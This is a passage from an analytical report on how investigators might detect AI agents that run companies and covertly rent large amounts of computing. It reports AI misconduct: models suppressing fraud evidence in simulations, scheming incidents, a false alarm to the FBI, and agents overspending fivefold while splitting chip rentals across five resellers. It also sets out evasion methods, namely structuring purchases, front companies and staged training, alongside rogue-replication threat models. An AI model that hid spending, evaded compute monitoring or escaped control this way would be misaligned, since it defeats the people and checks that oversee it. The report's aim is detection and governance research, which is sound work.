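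| Successor matching | Shared contacts, payments or software; registers, banks and providers | Joining unrelated users of the same model | Transfers once somebody finds the first company |

### Who could still talk

The loss of human insiders may matter less at the start of an investigation, even though it seems like the largest gap. None of the known first leads in the section on informants came from a defector inside the buying network. Outsiders exposed several of the networks, and an AI-run buyer has to deal with outsiders too.

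An AI-run buyer may create new witnesses by hiring people, as the Stockholm café did when it hired baristas. Qu and colleagues point to a platform called RentaHuman, where agents can already hire people for physical tasks.

People also report odd AI behaviour without being paid. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, about 0.4% of the total. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold, though some of the increase could be due to heavier use or more people posting. Most of these users were describing an AI system that worked for them, whereas a reseller sees only a customer's messages.

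Insiders matter more after an arrest, when someone like Asher Karni can explain the rest of the network in return for a shorter sentence. Investigators can't offer an AI system that deal, but with a court order they could obtain its messages and notes. These might be more complete than a person's memory, but they can contain false entries, as Vendo's did.

**Mistakes.** AI agents don't get drunk or boast to friends, but they do make strange purchases and invent facts. An important difference is that copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. Suppose a network has ten buyers, each with a 10% chance of making a mistake that exposes it. If the buyers are people whose mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one exposure is:

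*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%*

If the ten buyers are identical copies that all make the mistake or all avoid it, the chance that any of them makes it is only 10%, but an investigator who recognises the mistake can find all ten. The expected number of exposed buyers is one, the same as if they made mistakes independently. Real agents would fall between these two cases because each has its own instructions and history. An AI-run network may therefore go longer without a mistake and then collapse faster, if the investigator can tell its mistakes from those of unrelated companies using the same model.

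**Reports by AI systems.** An AI agent might also report its own organization. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that AI systems already working inside AI companies should report misconduct they come across by people or other AI systems. The same idea could apply to an agent that processes invoices for an AI-run buyer.

The evidence so far is discouraging. In a simulation with 16 recent models, most chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm for company profit, though some resisted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers, and treats both as alignment failures. If developers train models not to encourage whistleblowers, future models may be less likely to report anything themselves.

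AI systems can also raise false alarms. CBS News describes a simulation in which Claudius closed its vending business after ten days without a sale, noticed that a $2 fee was still being charged, and drafted an urgent email to the FBI about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

How often models report depends partly on what counts as a report. SnitchBench, a test that Willison ran in 2025, counts attempts to contact government agencies or the media but not emails to a company's own compliance or legal staff. This is sensible for measuring outside reporting, but in an AI-run organization an internal complaint might go to another copy of the same model, as it could have in Project Vend.

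An owner who doesn't want the AI to report its purchases can also choose which model to use. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of open models altered to remove their safety training. The altered versions complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals. These figures don't measure reporting, but they suggest that an owner could avoid a model with strong objections. Reports from AI systems that work for banks and resellers seem more promising, because the owner doesn't choose those systems.

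### One company and five resellers

Suppose a Delaware company with one genuine owner sells price forecasts. The owner lets AI agents run the company and approves up to $300,000 a month for computing. The agents decide that a new model would improve the forecasts, so they rent 800 H100 chips to train it, 160 through each of five resellers. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, each reseller charges $288,000 for a 30-day month, for a total of $1.44 million.

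The resellers obtain the chips from three cloud providers. Two resellers use provider A, two use B and one uses C.

Each reseller correctly sees an American customer that pays on time and wants 160 chips for forecasting. Name screening finds nothing, and the remote-access rule doesn't apply. If a reseller asks to speak to the owner, the owner can honestly confirm that the company exists and rents computing power. The call would reveal the problem only if the reseller mentioned the amount and the owner knew about the other four contracts.

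Providers A and B each supply 320 chips and C supplies 160, but their customers are the resellers. If the chips train one model together, A might notice regular bursts of data between two resellers' machines. The providers could link all 800 chips to one customer only if the resellers passed on the customer's identity and the providers compared it with each other.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a similar plan, in which cloud providers would verify customers and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using identifiers instead of legal names. Providers already record much of the necessary data, but the reporting is only partly in place.

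They also consider a customer who trains a model in stages, passing the partly trained model from one account to the next. The total work is the same, so the company in this example would pay for a similar number of chip-hours but use only 160 chips at a time. A job that takes five months on 800 chips would take 25 months. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and regard a delay to three years or more as effectively safe. The staged job would miss the developer's target but finish in under three years. A provider might notice that one account downloads a file and another then uploads one of about the same size.

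The other detectors see very different amounts:

- The company's bank sees all five payments, but has little reason to find them odd for a forecasting business.
- The customs service sees nothing, because the chips were already in the data centres. A satellite would show the same buildings as before.
- The company register lists the owner correctly.
- The provider of the AI model that manages the company may have the plan in plain words, if it keeps logs. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could cost about $75 a day to run, compared with $48,000 a day for the rented chips, so the most revealing account may also have one of the smallest bills.
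- The owner, or an accountant who reads one bank statement, sees nearly five times the approved spending.

The owner is therefore best placed to detect the concealment in this version. If the owner had ordered it instead, the company might pay through five front companies with accounts at five banks. No bank would then see the total, and the owner would have a false explanation ready. To connect the five companies, investigators would need a shared address, payment source or software setup, or a rule requiring providers to identify the customer behind each reseller.

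### Could anyone find such a buyer?

In November 2024, METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do, argued in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* that AI agents spread across many small, hidden groups of computers could be nearly impossible for the authorities to locate. This was a forecast, made when AI agents could do much less than they can now. Qu and colleagues similarly think cloud companies and governments can make self-sustaining agents rarer but can't rule them out, because such agents could spread across providers and countries and pay with cryptocurrency.

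The main reply is that advanced AI needs a lot of hardware. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier-level system needs at least eight to sixteen AI chips, and that some designs need 72 or more. Any agent relying on such a system must send its requests to a data centre, and a few companies run most of the suitable ones. The director called monitoring traffic to these data centres "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

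This reply is weaker than it sounds. Eight chips at $2.50 an hour each cost about $14,400 for a 30-day month, which is an ordinary rental that few providers would question. Traffic to a model provider shows only that somebody is using AI. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that honest developers generate so much of this traffic that its volume is not a reliable sign. Another of their interviewees thought it "futile" to try to tell agents from people by technical traces, and recommended watching for harmful behaviour instead.

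Payments are inconclusive too. At $75 a day per agent, model use costs about $27,000 a year for one agent and $27 million for a thousand. Splitting the larger bill among 100 companies makes it less conspicuous, at about $274,000 each. But the companies need a source of money, and an investigator who identifies one of them can ask its customers what they paid for.

The two views are easier to reconcile if they describe buyers of different sizes. Seferis and Fist's case for detection is about training frontier models, and they expect fewer than ten cloud providers to have the capacity for that. METR's argument is more convincing for small groups of agents that run existing models. Such groups are also the hardest to detect when a customer splits its use among accounts.

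Finding the buyer may also not be enough to stop it. A cloud provider will act quickly against a customer that steals computing time or attacks other systems. It has less reason to cut off a registered company that pays its bills and breaks no law, even if an investigator can show that no human understands what that company is doing. The provider could cut it off under its terms of service, but the buyer might rent from a competitor the same day.
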